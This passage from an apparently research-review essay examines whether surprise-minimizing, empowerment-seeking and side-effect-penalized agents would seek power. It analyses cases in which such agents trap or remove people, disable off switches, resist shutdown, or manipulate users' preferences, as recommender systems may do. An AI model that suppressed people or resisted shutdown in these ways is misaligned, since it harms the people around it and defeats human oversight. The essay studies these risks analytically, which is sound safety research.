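Two design choices also affected the result. First, the researchers set the free-energy agent's penalty for death at 100, although the preferences they had given it imply a penalty of about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer but covered much less of the grid. The researchers chose 100 because the agent then both survived and explored. Second, the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead although the food sources were eight moves apart, so it could not take the far corner into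 account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered a ten-step horizon too computationally demanding.

This free-energy agent is even less like SMiRL than the earlier one, because it also had an incentive to stay where it could observe the food.

Moreno-Bote is an author of both studies. In the 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat empowerment, the free energy principle and information gain as variations on maximizing path entropy. Variety is the natural standard for comparing drives within that framework, but researchers outside it have compared some of the same drives by other standards.

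### Does it help to know the environment?

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards by three standards: how quickly an agent discovers every state, how accurately it learns the effects of its actions, and how evenly it spreads its visits. The environments had 100 states, some of them grouped into rooms. A "sink" room was easy to enter and hard to leave, a "source" room had exits to many distant places, and actions in a "stochastic" room had random results. The agents started with no knowledge of the environment.

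One of the rewards, novelty, is −log of the share of time spent in a state, so an agent that seeks novelty in effect maximizes entropy. Across 135 types of environment, this agent spread its visits most evenly, which is close to what it was rewarded for. An agent that sought information gain about the effects of its actions did best by the other two standards, and an agent that sought an equal mixture of novelty and information gain was close to the best by all three.

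The empowerment agent did badly throughout because it saw no reward in exploring. Before the agent has tried an action, its model gives every state the same probability of coming next. All untried actions therefore have the same predicted results, and an unexplored place seems to offer no control. So the agent stayed where it had already been, usually in the sink. When the researchers gave it an exact model of the environment, it spent most of its time in the source room, which offered the most options.

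Gruaz and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring power. After 2,000 steps, they placed a reward somewhere in the environment, told the agent where it was, and measured how long the agent took to get there. The agents that had sought information gain did best. When the researchers didn't reveal the location, the agents that had sought novelty did best, because they kept returning to every part of the environment.

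Turner and colleagues' formula uses the best possible policy for each goal, so it fully counts options an agent doesn't know it has. In practice, an agent also needs to know how to reach its target, and spreading visits evenly across states isn't the quickest way to learn that. But knowledge alone doesn't put an agent in a good position. Once the information-gain agents had nothing left to learn, they behaved almost randomly, and random agents spent most of their time in the sink.

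*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested combining information gain with empowerment. Agents explored a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava for 10,000 steps in each of five runs. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice and slipping into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognized them, so it discovered more states per death.

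Mantiuk and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they trained an agent on images for a million steps. This time the empowerment agent explored the room it started in but never got through the narrow exit.

The empowerment agent on the first grid behaved much as a surprise minimizer would be expected to. One can't tell from discoveries and deaths whether an agent stays put because it has options there or because nothing changes. Neither study included an agent rewarded for familiarity, so the argument that a surprise minimizer first gains power and then neglects it still rests on the minimizer's objective and on examples such as the switch and the lock.

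### Would an ideal agent seek power for its own sake?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a sufficiently general agent would seek power even without a reward for it. Their argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, updates the probability of each from experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the exhaustive search with learning and predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies.

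The argument has four steps:

1. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's mixture of policies.
2. Researchers often use an estimate called variational empowerment, in which a learned model, much like DIAYN's discriminator, guesses the agent's actions from what happened afterwards. The estimate equals the true information minus the error of the guessing model.
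3. Hayashi and Takahashi equate that error with the penalty, so reducing the penalty raises variational empowerment.
4. As Self-AIXI learns, its performance approaches AIXI's and the penalty falls to 0. Variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and they conclude that AIXI maximizes empowerment as well.

If this worked, an agent would seek power out of curiosity as well as to gain reward, even if its official goal were as harmless as scientific discovery.

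The third step fails. A guessing model infers an action from its result, while a policy gives the probability of an action before anything has happened. In the room where four buttons each produce their own colour, an agent might press each button with probability 1/4, but anyone who then sees the lamp knows which button it pressed. Hayashi and Takahashi set the probability of the actions, given the results, equal to their probability under the policy. For a single action, the result then reveals nothing about the action, so the information between them is 0. The equation therefore holds only where the agent has no influence.

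Even if the third step were sound, the conclusion wouldn't follow from the fourth. Reducing the guessing model's error to 0 makes the estimate of empowerment accurate, even when empowerment is low. In the locked corner, the true information is 0 and a perfect guessing model has no error, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum over guessing models, which is also 0. Because this maximum isn't taken over the places the agent could go, it gives the agent no reason to leave.

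The convergence result is also weaker than the argument requires. It shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the optimum, but not that its behaviour does. If two actions are equally good, two agents can earn the same reward while choosing differently, so the penalty needn't disappear. The original Self-AIXI doesn't include the penalty, which is equivalent to setting the penalty's weight to 0. Hayashi and Takahashi note that if the optimal policy always takes the same action in the same situation, the penalty can have no effect on the agent's choice. Their paper includes no experiments that might support the conclusion independently.

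Reward alone can explain Hayashi and Takahashi's closing example more simply. An agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, whereas an empowerment seeker would choose the region with more options. But AIXI also counts later rewards. If it is unsure which actions will bring reward, more options give it more chances to find a good one, so it can prefer the same region.

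Turner and colleagues offer a sounder argument for this instrumental kind of power-seeking. But their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The theorems also count rearrangements of a goal without considering which goals designers are likely to choose. Turner and colleagues even give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a path that is much better for a few goals can have a high average even if it isn't the best path for most.

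Within those limits, they prove that if only long-run average reward matters, most goals make it optimal to avoid a state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off. An entropy maximizer fits this pattern, since being stuck in one state lowers its visitation entropy to 0. Surprise minimization is an exception because 0 is the best possible score, so in the long run being switched off is as good as sitting in the quietest room. A surprise minimizer has a reason to gain power only while something still disturbs it or might do so later.

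## Would a strong surprise minimizer suppress every source of disturbance?

A surprise minimizer that lives with people will rarely be free of disturbances. Rhinehart and colleagues warn in their paper on IC2 that if several robots were minimizing latent visitation entropy in the same environment, each would "likely learn to trap or disable the other robots" to end its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, an agent among living things "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it expects to avoid more uncertainty by cooperating with them. These are predictions, since the experiments included only moving dots, a box and video-game monsters.

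The argument behind the warning has four steps:

1. People and other agents are hard to predict.
2. What they do affects what the agent observes or believes.
3. A capable enough agent can remove that influence.
4. Removing it lowers the agent's surprise, so the agent gains by doing so.

### People as a source of surprise

Estimates of how predictable people are depend on the method used. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a common method that estimates the entropy of someone's choices and uses Fano's inequality to convert it into a ceiling on how often any forecast could be right. The ceiling also depends on how many options the analyst counts. If a shopper is equally likely to choose any of eight products, the entropy is 3 bits and the best forecast is right 12.5% of the time. If the analyst instead counts 100 million products as options, the same 3 bits give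 a ceiling of 90%. Some researchers therefore count only the items relevant to a person's interests.

The argument holds for SMiRL as long as people keep changing things. SMiRL's density model ignores the order of events, so even someone with a perfectly regular routine adds surprise.

But people also prevent changes. Someone who mends the roof and pays the electricity bill prevents leaks and power cuts, so removing that person could raise the agent's surprise.

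### Trapping or removing

Because SMiRL learns what is familiar, the agent also gets used to the company it has. Suppose it has watched a cat wander evenly through the eight rooms for 80 steps. It uses the add-one predictor, with a ninth possible observation for the cat being gone. Its total surprise over the next 100 steps depends on what happens to the cat:

| What the cat does | Surprise over 100 steps (bits) |
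|---|---|
| Keeps wandering | 305 |
| Disappears for good | 183 |
| Stays in one room | 138 |

Both interventions help, but the agent gains more by confining the cat, because it has seen the cat in the kitchen and has never seen the house without it. The difference grows only from 45 to 78 bits over 1,000 steps, so it matters little to a patient agent. Over a short episode, however, the agent has more reason to confine the cat than to destroy it.

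### What removal is worth

Whether suppression pays depends on its cost and on how much the agent values the future. If a disturbance adds 0.5 bits of surprise per step and the discount factor is γ, ending it for good is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) bits. That is 50 bits at γ = 0.99 and 5 bits at γ = 0.9. Suppose that removing the disturbance costs 10 bits once, and that hiding from it costs 3 bits and works equally well. The net gains, in bits, are:

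| Choice | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Put up with it | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it | 40 | −5 |
| Hide from it | 47 | 2 |

The agent hides in both cases. If it can't hide, it removes the disturbance only when γ is above 0.95. If hiding is possible but imperfect, at γ = 0.99 hiding has to block at least 86% of the disturbance to be better than removing it.

These figures hold only if removal always succeeds, but people resist. At γ = 0.99, an attempt that adds 10 bits of surprise whether or not it works is worth making only if the chance of success is above 20%. A failed attempt may also start a conflict, which would add more surprise and raise the required chance of success.

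In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the number of remaining steps replaces the discount factor. Removing the disturbance then lowers total surprise if more than 20 steps remain. Berseth and colleagues trained their Tetris, Doom and HauntedHouse agents in episodes of 500 steps, and the same disturbance would add 250 bits over an episode of that length.

A strong surprise minimizer might not suppress every disturbance, because removing some would cause more surprise than it prevented. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a lasting disturbance of 0.05 bits per step adds up to 5 bits of discounted surprise, so the agent would leave it alone if removing it caused 10 bits. As γ approaches 1, the total from any lasting disturbance grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed amount of surprise caused by removing it. A patient and capable agent would therefore suppress even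 small lasting disturbances, unless it could avoid the surprise by some other means that caused less surprise than removal.

### Cheaper ways out

An agent that sees only its surroundings might leave, block its sensor or learn to predict the disturbance. Whether these work depends on what its reward measures:

| Reward for | Leaving | Blocking the sensor | Learning to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | works | works | fails |
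| Observations that a model predicts well | works | works | works |
| Certain beliefs about the hidden state | fails | fails | works |
| Low latent visitation entropy | fails | fails | fails |
| IC2's difference between the last two | can work | can work | fails |

(The table assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and that the disturbance continues without it. Learning to predict works only as far as the disturbance is predictable.)

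Latent visitation entropy rules out all three alternatives to suppression, which makes it more attractive. An objective that keeps an agent out of the dark room can therefore make the agent more dangerous to whatever is outside. Agents in the IC2 experiments can still look away because their beliefs are imperfect, but better world models would make that harder.

None of these objectives rules out cooperation, but they require different things of people. If the agent is rewarded for being certain of its beliefs, people can satisfy it by announcing where they will be. If it is rewarded for minimizing latent visitation entropy, they have to reduce the total amount of change. For example, if a person adds 0.5 bits of surprise per step but prevents faults that would add 0.8, removing the person would increase surprise by 0.3 bits per step. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable,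 because it no longer needs the person once it can prevent the faults itself.

Several surprise minimizers in one place might also leave each other alone, because a robot that has settled in a quiet corner causes the others little disturbance. Kaiser and Hamann's simulated swarms became predictable in much this way, but their agents had no means of disabling a neighbour, so the simulations don't show whether agents that could disable a neighbour would do so.

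### Shutdown as a disturbance or as rest

Shutdown may be the biggest change a surprise minimizer could face or the least surprising outcome available to it, depending on how the designer scores the time after shutdown.

If shutdown ends the episode and the agent receives no further reward, whether the agent prefers shutdown depends on the sign of log p. With a countable set of observations, log p is never positive. After 80 steps with the wandering cat, continuing for 100 more gives a reward of about −305 bits, while ending the episode gives 0, so the agent has a reason to get itself switched off.

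With continuous observations, log p can be positive, and then the agent loses future reward if it shuts down. The sign can depend on the units. If a robot's joint angle varies with a standard deviation σ around its mean, the Gaussian reward that Berseth and colleagues use averages −ln σ − 0.5 per step. When σ is 0.1 radians, the average is 1.8, so the agent has a reason to keep running. The same motion measured in degrees has a σ of 5.7 and an average reward of −2.2, so the agent has a reason to stop.

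Their formula also leaves out a constant, ½ ln 2π, for each variable. This makes no difference in an episode of fixed length, because the constant changes every policy's total by the same amount. If the agent can end the episode, the constant can change whether it prefers to continue or stop. For a single variable with σ between about 0.24 and 0.61, the agent gains by continuing under the shortened formula and by stopping under the full one.

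The sign of the reward doesn't fully explain why SMiRL agents ended episodes early in Doom. For random play, Berseth and colleagues' entropy estimate was 19.9 on Defend the Line but −5.9 on Take Cover, so the average reward on Take Cover was positive, which should have discouraged early endings. We can't tell from the main Doom results what the agents would have done about an off switch, because the player was invulnerable and so had no way to end an episode.

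A designer could instead let the episode continue after shutdown, with a screen that stays black. If the agent has never seen a black screen, its surprise is the same as when the cat disappears for good. Over 100 steps that is 183 bits, compared with 305 for staying on with the wandering cat. Over 20 steps, shutdown produces 71 bits and staying on produces 61. Shutdown therefore reduces the agent's total surprise only if more than about 31 steps remain. If the agent has already confined the cat, staying on produces 138 bits over 100 steps, which is less than the 183 from shutdown, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

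A third possibility is to keep updating the agent's beliefs after shutdown without giving it new images. Its belief about a wandering cat's location would then spread over the whole house, and a reward based on latent visitation entropy would penalize this. The agent would therefore have a reason to confine the cat before being shut down.

### How avoiding side effects can mean stopping other people

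Researchers have observed a related kind of suppression in agents designed to leave the world as they found it. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designer can't list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study general penalties of the form

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state,

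where β determines how much side effects count. An obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. One of their measures of deviation is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, and a customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When the penalty was measured against the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible and the penalty applies no matter who causes a change. They call this behavior interference.

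The interference stopped when the penalty compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But in a second test, after earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, the agent put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent's help. The most successful penalties avoided both problems by comparing the effects of the agent's latest step, including delayed ones, with those of doing nothing for that step alone.

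*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete other tasks later. The agent took the sushi in every episode when the bonus was calculated exactly, and 0.64 times per episode on average when a neural network approximated it. The researchers then gave the agent the bonus only for tasks that it could also have completed after doing nothing. This reduced the average to 0 with exact calculations and 0.05 with the network. They prove that the change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, but not in random ones.

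They also give a formal test for this incentive, which removes the task reward and checks whether a default policy, such as doing nothing, still earns the highest possible bonus. If another policy earns more, the agent has a reason to interfere that is unrelated to its task. In a simple example, the default policy moves the agent from one state to another with no way back. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to stay in the first state unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first.

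A SMiRL agent has no task, and in an unstable environment doing nothing is not its best policy. Under this test, clearing rows in Tetris counts as interference, just as trapping a cat does. Using inaction as the baseline would remove the agent's reason to do either, eliminating useful behaviour along with dangerous behaviour. The designer would need some other way to specify which disturbances the agent may remove.

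Other kinds of agents have this problem too. Krakovna and colleagues expect that maximizing empowerment would encourage interference, since other people's irreversible actions can reduce an agent's options. *Be Considerate*, a 2021 paper that compares the future-task bonus with its own approach, describes the bonus as based on the agent's "own ability" to complete tasks, so the bonus doesn't include the customer's ability to eat the sushi.

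The 2018 experiments also included an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, but agents penalized for any change in their abilities did not. This pattern did not hold in another environment, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. As with SMiRL, the agent's response to shutdown depended on how the designers represented shutdown.

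### Making people easier to predict

An agent can also make people less surprising by changing their habits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that social media algorithms already do something similar. The 2021 forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes his book *Human Compatible*, which argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks benefits from making users more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Computing's *Social media* reports a similar claim from his BBC Reith Lectures.

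A surprise minimizer gains from predictability itself, but a recommender gains from predictable users only if they click more, so its incentive is less direct. The forum post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do, because changing people is difficult and the benefit may be tiny compared with that of showing them what they already like. However, the discussion mentions that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests at least some short-term planning.

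*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learning algorithms act on such incentives. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average 0. If its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step, so the program can accept some error now to make its next problem easier. Ordinary training did not lead it to do this. Training many programs in parallel and repeatedly replacing the worst with copies of the best often did, because this selection favoured programs that had made their own later predictions easier.

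They then simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built this influence into the simulation, so the experiment shows how selection affects its use but doesn't measure how strong it is in reality.

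Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, with Russell among the authors, simulated users whose choices are less random when they have certain preferences. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement moved users far from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region. A short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The researchers then rewarded the long-term recommender for also choosing items that users would have valued with their original preferences, or with those they would have developed under random recommendations. The results were:

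| Long-term recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra terms | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| With the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The protection worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They add that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

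Evidence about real products is mixed and mostly concerns the variety of what people consume. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of the shopping site Taobao in which the clicks of users who followed recommendations increasingly clustered together. It also describes a Spotify study in which people with varied listening habits were less likely to leave and more likely to pay. If variety caused these differences, Spotify would lose money by narrowing its listeners' tastes.

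Recent simulations also give mixed results. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), almost all the recommenders led individual users to explore more but reduced the overall diversity of consumption by as much as 28%. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), based on Amazon and Last.fm data, strong recommendations could increase the variety of what a person consumed at first, but that variety then declined steadily. Users became more alike on Amazon but hardly did so on Last.fm.

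Both simulations could be right, because one compares levels of recommender influence and the other follows a trend. Neither shows that a recommender changed people to make them easier to predict. A narrower range of purchases could also result from offering people more of what they already like.

### Limits on minimization

A short planning horizon should discourage suppression that requires an initial sacrifice, as the calculation with γ = 0.9 shows. However, a low γ doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0 on a game in which one action earns more now and the other earns more at the next step. In three of five runs, the agent chose the second action 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its actions, it often chose the second action again just as the reward from its previous choice arrived, and its learning algorithm credited that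 reward to the new choice.

One proposed solution is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that each benefits from changes made by another. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. A household robot, for example, would work in a different house each day, so it would have less to gain from reorganizing any one of them.

Designers can also choose what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues suggest specifying tasks this way, because an agent has no reason to control what its observations leave out. If its observations left out people, the agent would have no reason to trap them, but it would also have no reason to notice that it was hurting them. Berseth and colleagues also suggest using surprise minimization as a safeguard that penalizes unusual behaviour the designer probably didn't intend, but they did not test this.

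Replacing minimization with a target range would give the agent a point at which to stop. Suppose a cat adds 3 bits of entropy and a person independently adds 2, and the agent is penalized only when the total is outside 2 to 4 bits. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to remove at least 1 bit, which it can do by confining either the cat or the person. Confining both would bring the total to 0, so the agent has a reason to leave one free.

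A target range for entropy doesn't determine which source of disturbance the agent suppresses. The agent can also still have a reason to take precautions. If the person is confined and the total is 3 bits, a visitor who would add 2 more and push the total above the range gives the agent a reason to lock the front door. The lower limit can also give it a reason to resist shutdown, since a black screen has no entropy and would fall below that limit. None of the main experiments by Berseth, Rhinehart or Hugessen and their colleagues used a target range for entropy, so they provide no evidence about whether it would work.

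Another option is to match a target distribution. If the target gives each of the eight rooms a probability of 1/8, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is 0 bits when the cat wanders evenly and 3 bits when it stays in one room. The agent would then receive a penalty of 3 bits per step for confining the cat, but it would also have a reason to wake a cat that slept too long in the kitchen. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish having no incentive to change human preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they say the first is often better.

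Researchers have not routinely built in such limits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, which both seeks and avoids surprise, has no safeguard against damaging its surroundings or itself, and leave safety constraints to future research.
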